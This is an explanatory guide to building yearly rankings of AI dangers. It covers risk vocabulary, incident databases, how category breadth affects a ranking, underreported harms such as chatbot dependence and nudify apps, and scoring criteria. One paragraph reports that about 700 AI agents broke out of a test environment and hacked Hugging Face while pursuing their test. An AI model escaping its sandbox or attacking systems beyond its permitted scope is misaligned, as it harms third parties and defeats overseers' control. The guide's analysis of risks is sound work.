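# How to rank AI technologies by danger and forecast which will cause harm in a given year

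## What a yearly ranking of AI dangers claims

A yearly ranking of AI dangers lists, in order, the AI technologies or uses of AI that its compilers think people should worry about most in the coming year. Newspapers, patient-safety organisations, government departments and academic groups publish such lists, with entries ranging from telephone scams to software that escapes its makers' control. Compilers of similar-looking lists often answer quite different questions, so anyone judging a list has to find out which question its compilers were answering.

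Suppose an entry reads "voice-clone scams, the number one AI danger of 2027". Taken literally, the writer is claiming that these scams will happen in 2027, that they will hurt people, and that they will do more harm than anything else on the list. But the writer may only have wanted the public to hear about voice cloning soon.

### The vocabulary

The terms needed to make such a sentence precise come from ordinary safety work, and a staircase can illustrate them. A loose stair carpet is a *hazard*, meaning something that could cause harm. *Harm* is damage that has actually happened, such as a wrist broken by tripping on the carpet. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, and *likelihood* is the probability that it happens within a stated *period*, the time the forecast covers. *Risk* is the possibility of harm, described by its likelihood and severity together. *Deployment*,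 a term from the technology industry, is the release of a technology into real use. For the staircase, that is the day a family moves in, since the carpet can't hurt anyone while the house is locked and empty.

*Expected harm* puts likelihood and severity into one number: multiply the likelihood of each possible outcome by its severity, then add up the results. Say that over one year the family faces a 10% chance of a fall that ends in bruises, with a severity of 1, and a 0.5% chance of a fall that ends in a broken hip, with a severity of 100. The expected harm is

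0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

The broken hip is twenty times less likely than the bruises but supplies five-sixths of the total, because someone judged it to be 100 times as bad. If they had chosen 10 instead, the bruises would make up the larger share.

Official definitions mostly agree with this usage, but they differ in ways that affect comparisons between lists. The entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an international dictionary of electrical terms, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and notes that French speakers also use *risque* for the hazard itself. English speakers do much the same when they title a list of things "top ten risks". OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", including products, substances and activities. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental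 economic organisation, defines an "AI incident" as an event or circumstance in which an AI system led to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which it plausibly could. OPSS could therefore list a voice-cloning app as a hazard, while the OECD would list the circumstance of somebody developing or using one dangerously. The wider OPSS definition suits a ranking of technologies better, since the candidates include capabilities and products as well as events.

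What counts as harm is also unclear. The OECD includes injury, property damage, violations of human rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. OPSS goes further and says harm can include not receiving a benefit. A compiler who counts only injuries and lost money will rank fake sexual images of real people much lower than a compiler who counts rights and psychological damage, even if the two agree on all the facts.

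The risk from a hazard also depends on exposure. The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if many people live nearby. By the same reasoning, nobody can assign a single level of risk to "voice cloning" without specifying who is exposed to it and for how long.

The likelihood of an event depends on the period it covers, which is easy to overlook. The British Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* treats likelihood as the chance that a scenario occurs at least once in the assessment timescale, so a longer timescale gives a higher figure even when the yearly chance stays the same. If an event has a 5% chance of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With AI, the yearly chance is itself likely to change as a technology spreads, so dividing a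 five-year figure by five is a poor way to estimate next year's.

### From idea to harm

Before an AI technology does damage that anyone can count, several things usually have to happen in turn. Somebody shows that a capability exists, somebody builds a product on it, and people adopt the product. Then somebody misuses it, or it fails. Harm follows, and finally somebody notices the harm. Voice cloning has been through the whole chain:

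1. Capability: researchers show that a computer model can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording.
2. Product: companies put the model behind a simple website, where a customer uploads a clip and types the words to be spoken.
3. Adoption: audiobook producers, game studios and hobbyists take it up, and so do criminals.
4. Misuse: a fraudster rings a grandmother in her grandson's voice, claiming to be in jail and in need of money.
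5. Harm: she sends the money.
6. Notice: she tells her bank, the police or a reporter, or she is too embarrassed to tell anyone.

"Dangerous idea", "dangerous technology" and "dangerous deployment" refer to different points in this chain, though headline writers use them interchangeably. Voice cloning was a dangerous idea as soon as researchers had shown that it worked. It became a dangerous technology once the public could use it in a product. A dangerous deployment is a specific use of the technology, such as a service that clones any voice without checking whose it is, or a gang's use of that service. A studio that clones its own actor's voice with permission uses the same technology but hardly belongs on a list of dangers.

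A yearly ranking depends on how many steps remain before a technology causes harm. A capability that researchers first showed last month would still have to be built into a product, find users and be misused before the year ends, while voice cloning can do harm with one more phone call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes many of the tools for making fake audio, images and video as free or cheap, and usable anonymously and without technical skill. It also cites documented cases in which criminals impersonated executives and family members.

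Many forecasts predict the adoption of AI tools but not the later steps that lead to harm. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC, the British government's cyber-security centre, judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into computers. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the yearly State of AI Report, counts as correct the report's 2022 prediction that generative audio tools would soon attract a large following among developers. Both forecasts are relevant to how much harm to expect, but a reader who treats either as a forecast of harm is assuming the remaining steps.

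The chain is a simplification, and at least two kinds of harm don't follow it. The first comes from a capability still under test, before any customer has adopted it. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete the test, as ABC News reported in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). A compiler who considered only products on sale would have missed this. The second kind comes from what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, which arise from widespread use across society. If AI pushes people out of work, or they come to depend on a chatbot for company, there may be no misuse or malfunction, because the product is doing what its makers intended.

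Fraudsters were phoning grandparents and posing as relatives long before they could clone a voice, so victims would have lost some of the money anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a new model's release adds to what existing technology already made possible. A compiler who attributes every family-emergency scam to voice cloning overstates the harm it causes, though nobody seems able to say by how much. Bengio and colleagues find too little systematic data on AI-enabled crime to judge how much AI raises the overall risk.

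This is partly because of the last link. Most of the evidence on fake content comes from incident databases, which are public collections of reported cases where an AI system was involved in harm. Victims and companies often don't report cases because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. The number of reported cases has risen considerably since 2021, which could reflect more harm, more people looking for it, or both.

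### Three senses of "matter most"

Even with the definitions settled, "the AI technologies that will matter most this year" can mean three things.

The simplest reading of a yearly ranking is that it orders AI technologies by the total harm each causes between January and December, from most to least. This favours technologies already in wide use, and someone can at least try to check the ranking afterwards.

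Someone worried about catastrophes may use "danger" to mean later danger, which is how much the year's events raise the chance of a great harm after that year. For example, a laboratory might demonstrate a new capability in March that injures nobody until 2031. The demonstration could still be the year's most important event in this sense, so counting the year's victims would not show whether the ranking was right.

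A ranking can also order technologies by how much harm a warning would prevent. That depends on the audience as much as on the technology, because it matters whether readers already know about the danger and whether they can do anything about it. A moderate hazard with an easy remedy can rank above a terrible one that everybody has heard of. Such a list is hard to grade, because an entry whose warning prevents the harm will look like a mistake.

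An example with invented figures shows how much these readings can differ. It compares voice-clone scams, a hospital note-taking tool with a faulty default setting, and a new AI agent that is good at breaking into power-grid computers.

| Hazard | Expected harm in the year | Rise in the chance of a later disaster | Harm a warning would avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone scams | 100 | 0.02 percentage points | 5 |
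| Faulty note-taking tool | 20 | none | 15 |
| Grid-hacking agent | 2 | 0.5 percentage points | 1 |

Three compilers could agree on every number in the table and still publish different lists under the same headline, because the order depends on what they rank by. A ranking by harm done in the year puts the scams first, then the note-taking tool, then the agent. A ranking by later danger puts the agent first, then the scams, then the tool. A ranking by the value of a warning puts the tool first, because hospitals can change the setting once they know about it, while most people have already heard about the scams and the grid operators already know about the agent.

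The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts about global risks of every kind. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th for 2026, 30th for the two years to 2028 and 5th for the ten years to 2036. A danger that simply grows with time would not fall from 8th to 30th and then rise to 5th. The ranks probably moved this way because the questions differed. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to set off a material global crisis, and 4% of them, perhaps fifty people, picked AI. The two longer-range rankings used severity scores. The World Economic Forum interprets the 30th place as meaning that respondents saw AI's harms as still fairly distant, or as part of other entries such as misinformation and armed conflict. If they counted AI's harms under other entries, the low rank reflects how the organisers divided up the list as much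 as it reflects the danger of AI.

### Who publishes these lists

What people who compile danger rankings mean by them depends a lot on who will use the list, and few state their meaning explicitly.

Journalists mostly write to help general readers decide what deserves their attention. ABC News compiled its round-up in September 2026, after the heads of the largest AI companies had issued public warnings, and the analysts it interviewed disagreed sharply about how likely AI was to escape human control. The word "can" in the title of OODA Loop's *10 ways AI can inflict unprecedented damage in 2026* implies that ten hazards exist, but not how likely they are. Editors may not be ranking danger at all. In TechTarget's *Q&A* (2026), Amy Nordrum of *MIT Technology Review* explained that the magazine's reporters brainstormed big trends and the latest advances to produce its list of ten things that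 matter in AI. The list included AI-assisted scams and deepfakes alongside robot training data and China's open-source models.

Safety bodies write for people who can fix the hazards they describe. In its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief*, the patient-safety organisation ECRI picks the dangers that it believes "warrant the greatest attention this year". This is close to choosing dangers by how useful a warning about them would be.

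Governments use their lists to prepare for emergencies. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) sets out the likelihood and potential impact of serious risks to the country, for businesses and voluntary groups that have to plan for them. This register is the wrong place to look for a verdict on AI in the coming year. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the 2025 edition had referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government had covered it in a separate analysis of medium- and long-term challenges. The government's technology department also keeps a separate register of AI risks, which includes scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system.

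Research groups tend to assess risks over longer periods and to want to influence policy. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged how severe the harms from 24 kinds of AI risk could become over five years, and who is responsible for addressing them. These judgments help a legislator decide where to put stronger controls. The study gives no probabilities for any single year, so a journalist would need to get those elsewhere to turn it into a list of next year's dangers.

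## Gathering the candidates and the harms that lists leave out

After deciding which question the ranking should answer, the compiler lists the candidates to rank. This list determines much of the result. A harm left off it can't be ranked, and an entry can rise several places just because the compiler defined it more broadly than the others.

### How wide to draw an entry

Suppose a draft list contains both "deepfakes", meaning realistic fake pictures, video or sound of real people, and "voice-cloned calls to relatives". The calls are one kind of deepfake. Deepfakes also include fake video calls from a company's boss, invented speeches by politicians and fake sexual images of schoolgirls. The broader entry must therefore rank at least as high as the calls on any measure of total harm, so readers learn nothing from seeing it ranked higher.

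Splitting or merging categories changes real counts in the same way. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, sorted 1,331 reported incidents involving children into broad categories of harm and narrower types within them. Among the broad categories, psychological harm comes second with 409 incidents, behind harm to a child's dignity and identity with 475. Among the narrower types, sexualization has 316 incidents and sexual exploitation 131, while the largest psychological type, addiction or compulsive use, has only 79. A compiler could therefore use the same data to rank psychological harm higher by leaving it whole or lower by splitting it.

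The width of the categories can change a study's findings as well as a ranking. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator in *Whose Risks Count?*. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not warned of that kind of harm either before the incident or in its next filing. When they sorted harms into 24 kinds, companies had missed 50% of the incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broad kinds, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted.

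Entries on the same list should be roughly equal in breadth, though no particular breadth is correct. A workable rule is to split an entry when preventing the harms it covers would require different actions. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses this reasoning to separate AI systems that their developers built to do harm from ordinary systems that users misuse. The two overlap in practice, but stopping the harm means dealing with different people. "Deepfakes" also needs to be split, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment to someone posing as a customer's grandson, but that doesn't help a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her.

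Writing each entry to a fixed pattern also helps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a pattern that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event harms them, and over what period. "Voice cloning" then becomes something like "Among Americans over 65 who answer their own phone, how many lose money in a calendar year to a caller using a relative's cloned voice?"

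The pattern also gives a rough test for entries that are too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues search an incident database for cases that match every part of a question and cases that match only some. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would return few full matches and many near misses, such as cases involving adults, or teenagers who survived. A high ratio of near misses to full matches suggests that the entry should be wider.

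### Where candidates come from

The largest existing list of candidates is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from other people's work. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked the documents' authors what else to include, and followed up references. They copied each risk in its original wording and sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information" and "environmental harm". The first release, in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 documents. The fourth version contained more than 1,700, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and Allmendinger and colleagues give the current figures as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

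The repository is good for finding gaps. When it covered 65 documents, the average document touched on 8 of the 24 kinds, and the most thorough touched on 19. Anyone who starts from a single published list will therefore probably miss most of the 24.

A category's share of entries is a poor guide to its importance, because the number of entries depends on how finely people split their lists. In the 65-document version, risks from AI systems interacting with one another and risks of growing inequality and worse jobs each made up 3% of entries. But 41% of the documents mentioned inequality and jobs, while only 5%, or about three documents, mentioned interacting systems. Those few documents evidently covered the subject in great detail.

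Incident databases cover harms that have already happened, and researchers mostly use three. Volunteer editors at the AI Incident Database review news reports sent in by contributors and group them by event. Curators compile the AIAAIC repository, which includes controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports automatically. Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them.

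What counts as an "incident" varies within these databases. Hoffmann points out that some entries in the AI Incident Database describe one event, while others rest on a news article that combined many cases. The database's editors write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that grouping self-driving cars with chatbots makes trends very hard to see.

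Mylius and colleagues had already released a tool that uses a language model to sort the entries by type of harm and severity. Using data sorted this way, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents. That is a reason to look for several entries under "deepfakes" when compiling a list of technologies, but it doesn't mean these systems do half of all the damage.

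Neither source is much help with products that came out last month. For those, compilers use horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change in places such as product launches, research papers and online forums. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) automate part of this search in *RiskLens*. They collected 2,034 past incidents, along with 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software. Given a new product, their system ranks the past incidents by how closely they resemble it in features such as technology, setting and intended users. Someone looking at a new companion app might get a list of things that went wrong with earlier ones.

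In tests, a language model acting as judge preferred the system's suggestions to those of a simpler method 86.2% of the time. A language model had also labelled the training examples, so the result is weak evidence of whether the matched incidents predict harm. The trial with 21 human users may be more useful to a compiler, because it led the researchers to add 13 features to their original scheme, including which vulnerable groups a product affects and what safeguards it already has.

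### Comparing the lists with recorded incidents

Lists of feared risks can be checked against records of actual harm. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, using three sources. They took developers' views from model cards, which are short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. The cards were those on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of July 2024.

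Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's placeholder text. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks from the other risk sections. After removing duplicates, they had a catalog of 2,863 risks.

They took researchers' views from the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks, and actual harms from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They sorted the risks and incidents into MIT's seven domains. The table shows the share of each source that fell into five of those domains.

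| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Malicious use and misinformation together make up 35% of the incidents, compared with 23% of researchers' risks and 14% of developers'. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot in both groups.

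The finding depends partly on which domains one adds together. Malicious use alone comes third among the incidents, behind discrimination and toxic content at 27% and system failures at 24%. Developers write most about those two domains, so their lists do cover 51% of the incidents in the database.

A risk's share of a list is also a poor guide to how common the writer thinks it is. A researcher who mentions fraud once and then describes six separate economic effects has given fraud a seventh of the list, but may well think it the most common of the seven. The developers' shares are even harder to interpret, because Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks for the comparison, including copies. A warning on a popular model's card therefore counts again every time somebody pastes it into another card.

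GPT-4o also did the sorting. When the researchers tested it on the MIT repository, which people had already categorized, its choices matched theirs 83% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures. A manual check of the catalog found under 1% of its entries misplaced, but it covered only the developers' risks, not the incidents.

Any of these problems could explain the gap between researchers' 17% and the incidents' 22% for malicious use, but the developers' 4% is harder to explain this way. People who publish models do seem to write much less about how criminals might use them than about biased or wrong answers.

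Socioeconomic and environmental harm shows the reverse pattern, making up 18% of the risks researchers identify and 4% of incidents. Such harms develop slowly and seldom lead to a news story about a particular AI system, so Rao and colleagues don't conclude from the gap that researchers worry too much about jobs and inequality. The low count could reflect little harm or little reporting, and the database alone isn't enough to tell which.

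### What news reports leave out

A harm usually enters an incident database only if it looks like an event and a reporter hears about it and thinks it worth covering. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. A fake video of a company's finance chief fits that definition and is readily covered by reporters, but a gradual loss of skill among people who let a chatbot do their thinking has no date on which it happened. People who secretly use AI at work or in their studies have good reason to hide it, so reporters are less likely to hear about any harm that results.

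Li and colleagues also found malicious use to be the most common cause of harm in their incidents, with 198 cases. But Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database may over-represent misuse because public debate has concentrated on it. If so, the true share of misuse is lower than the 22% that Rao and colleagues report, and developers' neglect of it is somewhat less glaring than it looks.

The study of children's incidents shows how this kind of filtering skews a list. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 cases from the OECD monitor and the rest from the other two databases, and two team members coded each case. The cases lean heavily towards sexual images, which leave evidence and alarm people. The researchers warn readers not to infer that sexualization is a bigger problem than dependence on chatbots or subtle persuasion, which build up in private. Their codebook had a category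 for desensitization, a plausible effect of years of disturbing content, but they placed no incidents in it. All 1,331 accounts come from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none from children.

Jiao and colleagues can't say how large the bias is, because they used the same news reports that cause it. Their coders also agreed on harm categories only well enough to support tentative conclusions. But the pattern is what one would expect if harms without a dramatic moment mostly go unrecorded.

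The bias may also change from year to year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but coverage then drops off as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect, which would make it harder to project a trend from incident counts.

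### Emotional reliance on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is designed to hold personal conversations, often in the voice of an invented character. People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT in much the same way. Until recently, lists of AI dangers gave little space to users becoming dependent on either kind of chatbot.

In the 65-document version of the MIT repository, "overreliance and unsafe use" accounted for 4% of risks, and about a third of the documents mentioned it. Even these figures overstate the attention each harm in the category got, because the category combines very different harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines it to include both emotional dependence and trusting AI too far in a medical emergency. Allmendinger and colleagues use the same heading for Tesla's warnings about its driver-assistance features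 and for harms from chatbots, though a driver who stops watching the road and a lonely teenager need very different help.

Incident data would not have corrected the lists. In the table above, overreliance and loss of agency make up 7% of the risks researchers listed but only 2% of incidents, so a compiler who relied on incident data in January 2025 would have ranked chatbot dependence even lower.

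There were early signs in 2023, when Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and testers found it discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The harm became widely known in 2024, when news broke that a fourteen-year-old had died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on the service Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues observe that such a relationship can end badly without any single reply crossing a safety limit, so a company that checks replies one at a time can miss the danger. Bereaved families sued, alleging that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these cases.

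By then OpenAI had reported, in October 2025, that about 0.15% of its users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that rate would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues used this percentage to estimate how much the databases were missing. They asked how often, in conversations where Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied the number of users by OpenAI's 0.15% to get the number of relevant conversations, and then by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July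 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor reply (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The entries are misleading about the trend as well as the scale. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of poor replies rose by about two-thirds. Over the same period, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 concern individual people, while three describe safety tests and three are general accounts of the problem.

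These rough figures assume that every company's chatbot behaves like OpenAI's and attracts similar users, and Mengesha and colleagues allow for the estimates of poor replies being off by a factor of two either way. In this report's terms, the four million poor replies are hazards rather than harms, since many of the people who got one will not have been injured. But even if only one in ten thousand led to an injury, that would be 400 cases in 2025, and the database has a handful.

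Surveys give a better idea of how many people are exposed. In April and May 2025, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, and 12% said they did so for emotional support. In October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 reported using AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. Character.AI's monthly users rose from 28 million in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

Nobody has shown how many of these people are worse off for it. Some presumably have no one else to talk to, and a full account of the harm would subtract whatever good the chatbots do them. People who rank dangers are still divided. ECRI put chatbots first among its health hazards for 2026, while the experts in MIT's survey gave overreliance a low severity score.

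### Tools that make sexual images of real people

Several companies sell apps, often called "nudify" apps, that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Unlike dependence on a chatbot, the harm from these apps shows up clearly in incident databases, but it was hard to find in lists of risks because of where the compilers filed it.

In MIT's scheme, sexual imagery is the last example under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", after plagiarism and impersonation for money. Child sexual abuse material is under a different heading, "exposure to toxic content", next to hate speech and profanity. Someone reading only the 24 category titles wouldn't think of a fake nude of a girl being passed around her school. Model cards were no better. Rao and colleagues cite a text-to-video model whose card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which is accurate but unlikely to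 alert anyone to the danger.

Hoffmann dates image generators of this sort to about 2017 but says that incidents surged only when nudify apps and pornographic video generators became widely available. In the chain from capability to harm, the dangerous capability existed for years before products let people with no skill use it in a few minutes.

The danger became hard to overlook in 2023, when students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudifying app on photographs of their female classmates and shared the results in group chats. None of the girls had used the app. Li and colleagues also found that most of the reported harm from generative AI fell on people who had not used the system involved. A list that starts from what a product might do to its users tends to miss these people. When Li and colleagues could identify the nudifying tool, its makers had built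 it on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, so the model's developer had no say in how people used the tool.

In the children's data, sexualization and sexual exploitation together account for 447 of 1,331 incidents, or a third. Some of these involve images of invented children, so the number that depict a real victim is lower, but Jiao and colleagues don't report by how much. They coded malicious use as the main cause in only 100 of the 447. In 138 the main cause was a breach of the norms of the setting, such as a school, and in 78 it was a failure to follow rules or regulations. A compiler who treated the whole subject as criminal misuse would have missed most of these incidents.

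Incident counts don't measure the number of victims. The Almendralejo case counts as one incident, however many girls were in the pictures. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sexual deepfakes are now common enough for population surveys to detect, and that surveys would work better than counting news stories.

### A procedure for catching missed entries

The lists and the databases failed in different ways on these two harms, so anyone compiling a list needs more than one check. The checks below take perhaps a few days for twenty or thirty candidates.

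1. Collect candidates from published lists, incident databases and recent product launches, and write each one to the four-part pattern of who, exposed to what, suffers which event, over what time.
2. Go through MIT's 24 kinds one by one, reading the definitions and examples as well as the titles. Where the draft has nothing, add a candidate or write down why not.
3. Split any entry that contains two groups of victims or calls for two different remedies. Where two entries differ only in detail, merge them. Later, once there are scores, try the ranking with the doubtful entries both split and merged, and tell readers if the top places change.
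4. Make a second list starting from people: children, the very old, patients, people who appear in images but never use the product. Ask what AI could do to each of them this year, and compare the answers with the first list.
5. For every candidate with many users and few incidents, ask whether a reporter could write the harm up as something that happened on a particular day. If not, ignore the low count and look for surveys, company data or clinicians' reports.
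6. Look for old capabilities that have just become easy. A free app that does what used to take a skilled person a week deserves an entry even if nobody has yet reported a victim.
7. Where there is no usable evidence on the amount of harm, write "unknown" and keep the entry. A blank or a zero will sink it before anyone has thought about it.

Step 5 would probably have identified dependence on chatbots, and steps 4 and 6 would probably have identified the nudify apps. This is weak evidence that the procedure works, because it is easy to write one that catches known cases. The procedure will also produce many candidates that turn out to cause little or no harm, which the scoring then has to remove.

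A talking toy with a chatbot inside is a harder case. Step 1 turns up two relevant incidents. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa assistant suggested that a ten-year-old touch a penny to a live plug, and in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. Step 3 splits the toy into at least three entries, because a filter on individual answers might stop the dangerous suggestion but wouldn't address the recordings or a five-year-old's preference for the toy over other children. The last entry involves no obvious event for a reporter to write about, and the child is too young to complain, so under step 7 it stays on the list with its harm marked as unknown until somebody surveys the parents.

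## Choosing the criteria

After listing the candidates, the compiler chooses criteria for judging them. Nine criteria cover most of what compilers use: severity, likelihood, the number of people exposed, reversibility, ease of causing the harm, gain to the wrongdoer, difficulty of prevention, speed of onset, and how much AI adds to what people could already do.

These criteria overlap a good deal. For a harm that strikes people one at a time, the expected harm in a year is roughly

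people exposed × chance of harm to each × severity for each person harmed.

Three of the nine criteria appear in that formula, and most of the others help estimate one of those three. Someone compiling the ranking counts ease twice if they rate a scam as likely because it is easy and then add points for ease.

### Measuring the amount of harm

Every ranking of dangers should include severity, but compilers differ in which outcome they score. A chatbot's wrong answer to a medical question usually does nothing, sometimes leads to a wasted appointment and very occasionally kills. Scoring the worst conceivable outcome gives nearly every hazard the top score, because almost anything can kill someone, while scoring the typical outcome ignores the rare deaths. The staircase calculation avoids both problems by giving each outcome its own likelihood. If that is too much work for thirty entries, the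 compiler should at least choose one kind of outcome, such as the worst expected in a normal year, and score it for every entry.

The number of people exposed is most useful when the chance of harm to each person is tiny. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI analysis that found more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. If one in ten million of them came to serious harm, that would be four people a day, or nearly 1,500 a year. That rate is hypothetical, and the estimate depends entirely on it. Exposure alone measures popularity, so ranking by it would put widely used, low-risk software such as spell-checkers near the top.

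Likelihood works well for rare events, where the compiler can estimate the chance of at least one in the period. It can't separate common events, because they all score close to 100%. Voice-clone scams and bad answers about medicines, for example, are both practically certain to happen at least once in 2027. To rank hazards like these, the compiler needs the expected number of cases, or the chance that the number passes a stated level.

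Reversibility helps to separate harms that look equally bad at first. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a fake nude once other people have copied it. The compiler will underrate a harm if they consider only the part that can be undone. For example, a refund doesn't restore a phone scam victim's confidence in answering calls.

### Judging what people will try, and what they could do anyway

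How easy a misuse is to carry out and how much the wrongdoer gains are criteria only for deliberate misuse, since an accident with a faulty hospital tool has no wrongdoer. They are most useful when a tool is too new to have a record, because criminals will probably soon take up something cheap and profitable that needs no skill. Criminologists at University College London used both to rate future AI crimes, along with harm and how hard each crime would be to defeat. Gain is misleading if the compiler counts only money, because students who share fake nudes of their classmates rarely do it for profit.

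Difficulty of prevention can raise or lower an entry's rank. The London group treated a crime as more worrying if it was hard to defeat, whereas ECRI lists only hazards that somebody can do something about. The first approach makes sense for ranking hazards by damage, since one that nobody can stop will do more of it, and the second for ranking them by how much good a warning will do. A compiler who hasn't decided which of these the ranking measures can easily score the criterion backwards.

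Speed of onset matters because a fast harm leaves little time to intervene. It also affects whether the damage occurs within the forecast year. Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, can still be severe or hard to stop.

A ranking of AI technologies, rather than of crimes in general, must consider how much AI adds to the harm, and that amount depends on the baseline. Suppose five companies release voice-cloning tools one after another, and each release raises the number of successful scams by 10%. Each company can truthfully say it added 10%, but scams are now 61% above their level before the first release, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. The 61% figure is the right one for ranking voice cloning as a technology, while 10% is right for judging one company's decision.

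### How ECRI chooses its ten hazards

ECRI's yearly list of health technology hazards goes back to 2008. Its engineers, clinicians and safety analysts nominate topics from incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and conversations with people who buy and use the equipment. They also consider thousands of problem reports. Staff from across the organisation and outside advisers then choose ten. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* names six factors that they weigh:

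- severity, meaning how likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death;
- frequency;
- breadth, meaning whether it affects many facilities or could spread to many people;
- insidiousness, meaning how hard it is to notice before errors pile up;
- public profile, which covers press coverage and the interest of regulators;
- preventability.

Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree. Any one of the other five factors can be enough to qualify a hazard, so the list can include both rare, deadly hazards and minor, widespread ones. ECRI gives no weights for the factors, so outsiders can't recompute the order. Its definition of severity also includes likelihood, so severity is hard to separate from frequency.

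Public profile fits poorly with the other criteria, because publicity doesn't make a device more dangerous, and hospital staff who have read about a hazard in the newspaper need the warning less. It still matters to ECRI's readers, because a hospital involved in a well-publicised failure may have to answer to regulators and the press. Members of the general public don't face that risk, so a compiler writing for them should leave the factor out.

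AI came first on ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2025, under the broad heading "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies". *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* explains that AI had spread from medical imaging to almost every part of healthcare, including diagnosis, record-keeping and appointment booking. Some of these systems affect patients' care even though nobody regulates them as medical devices. ECRI was also concerned about invented or misleading results and systems that work better for some groups of patients than for others.

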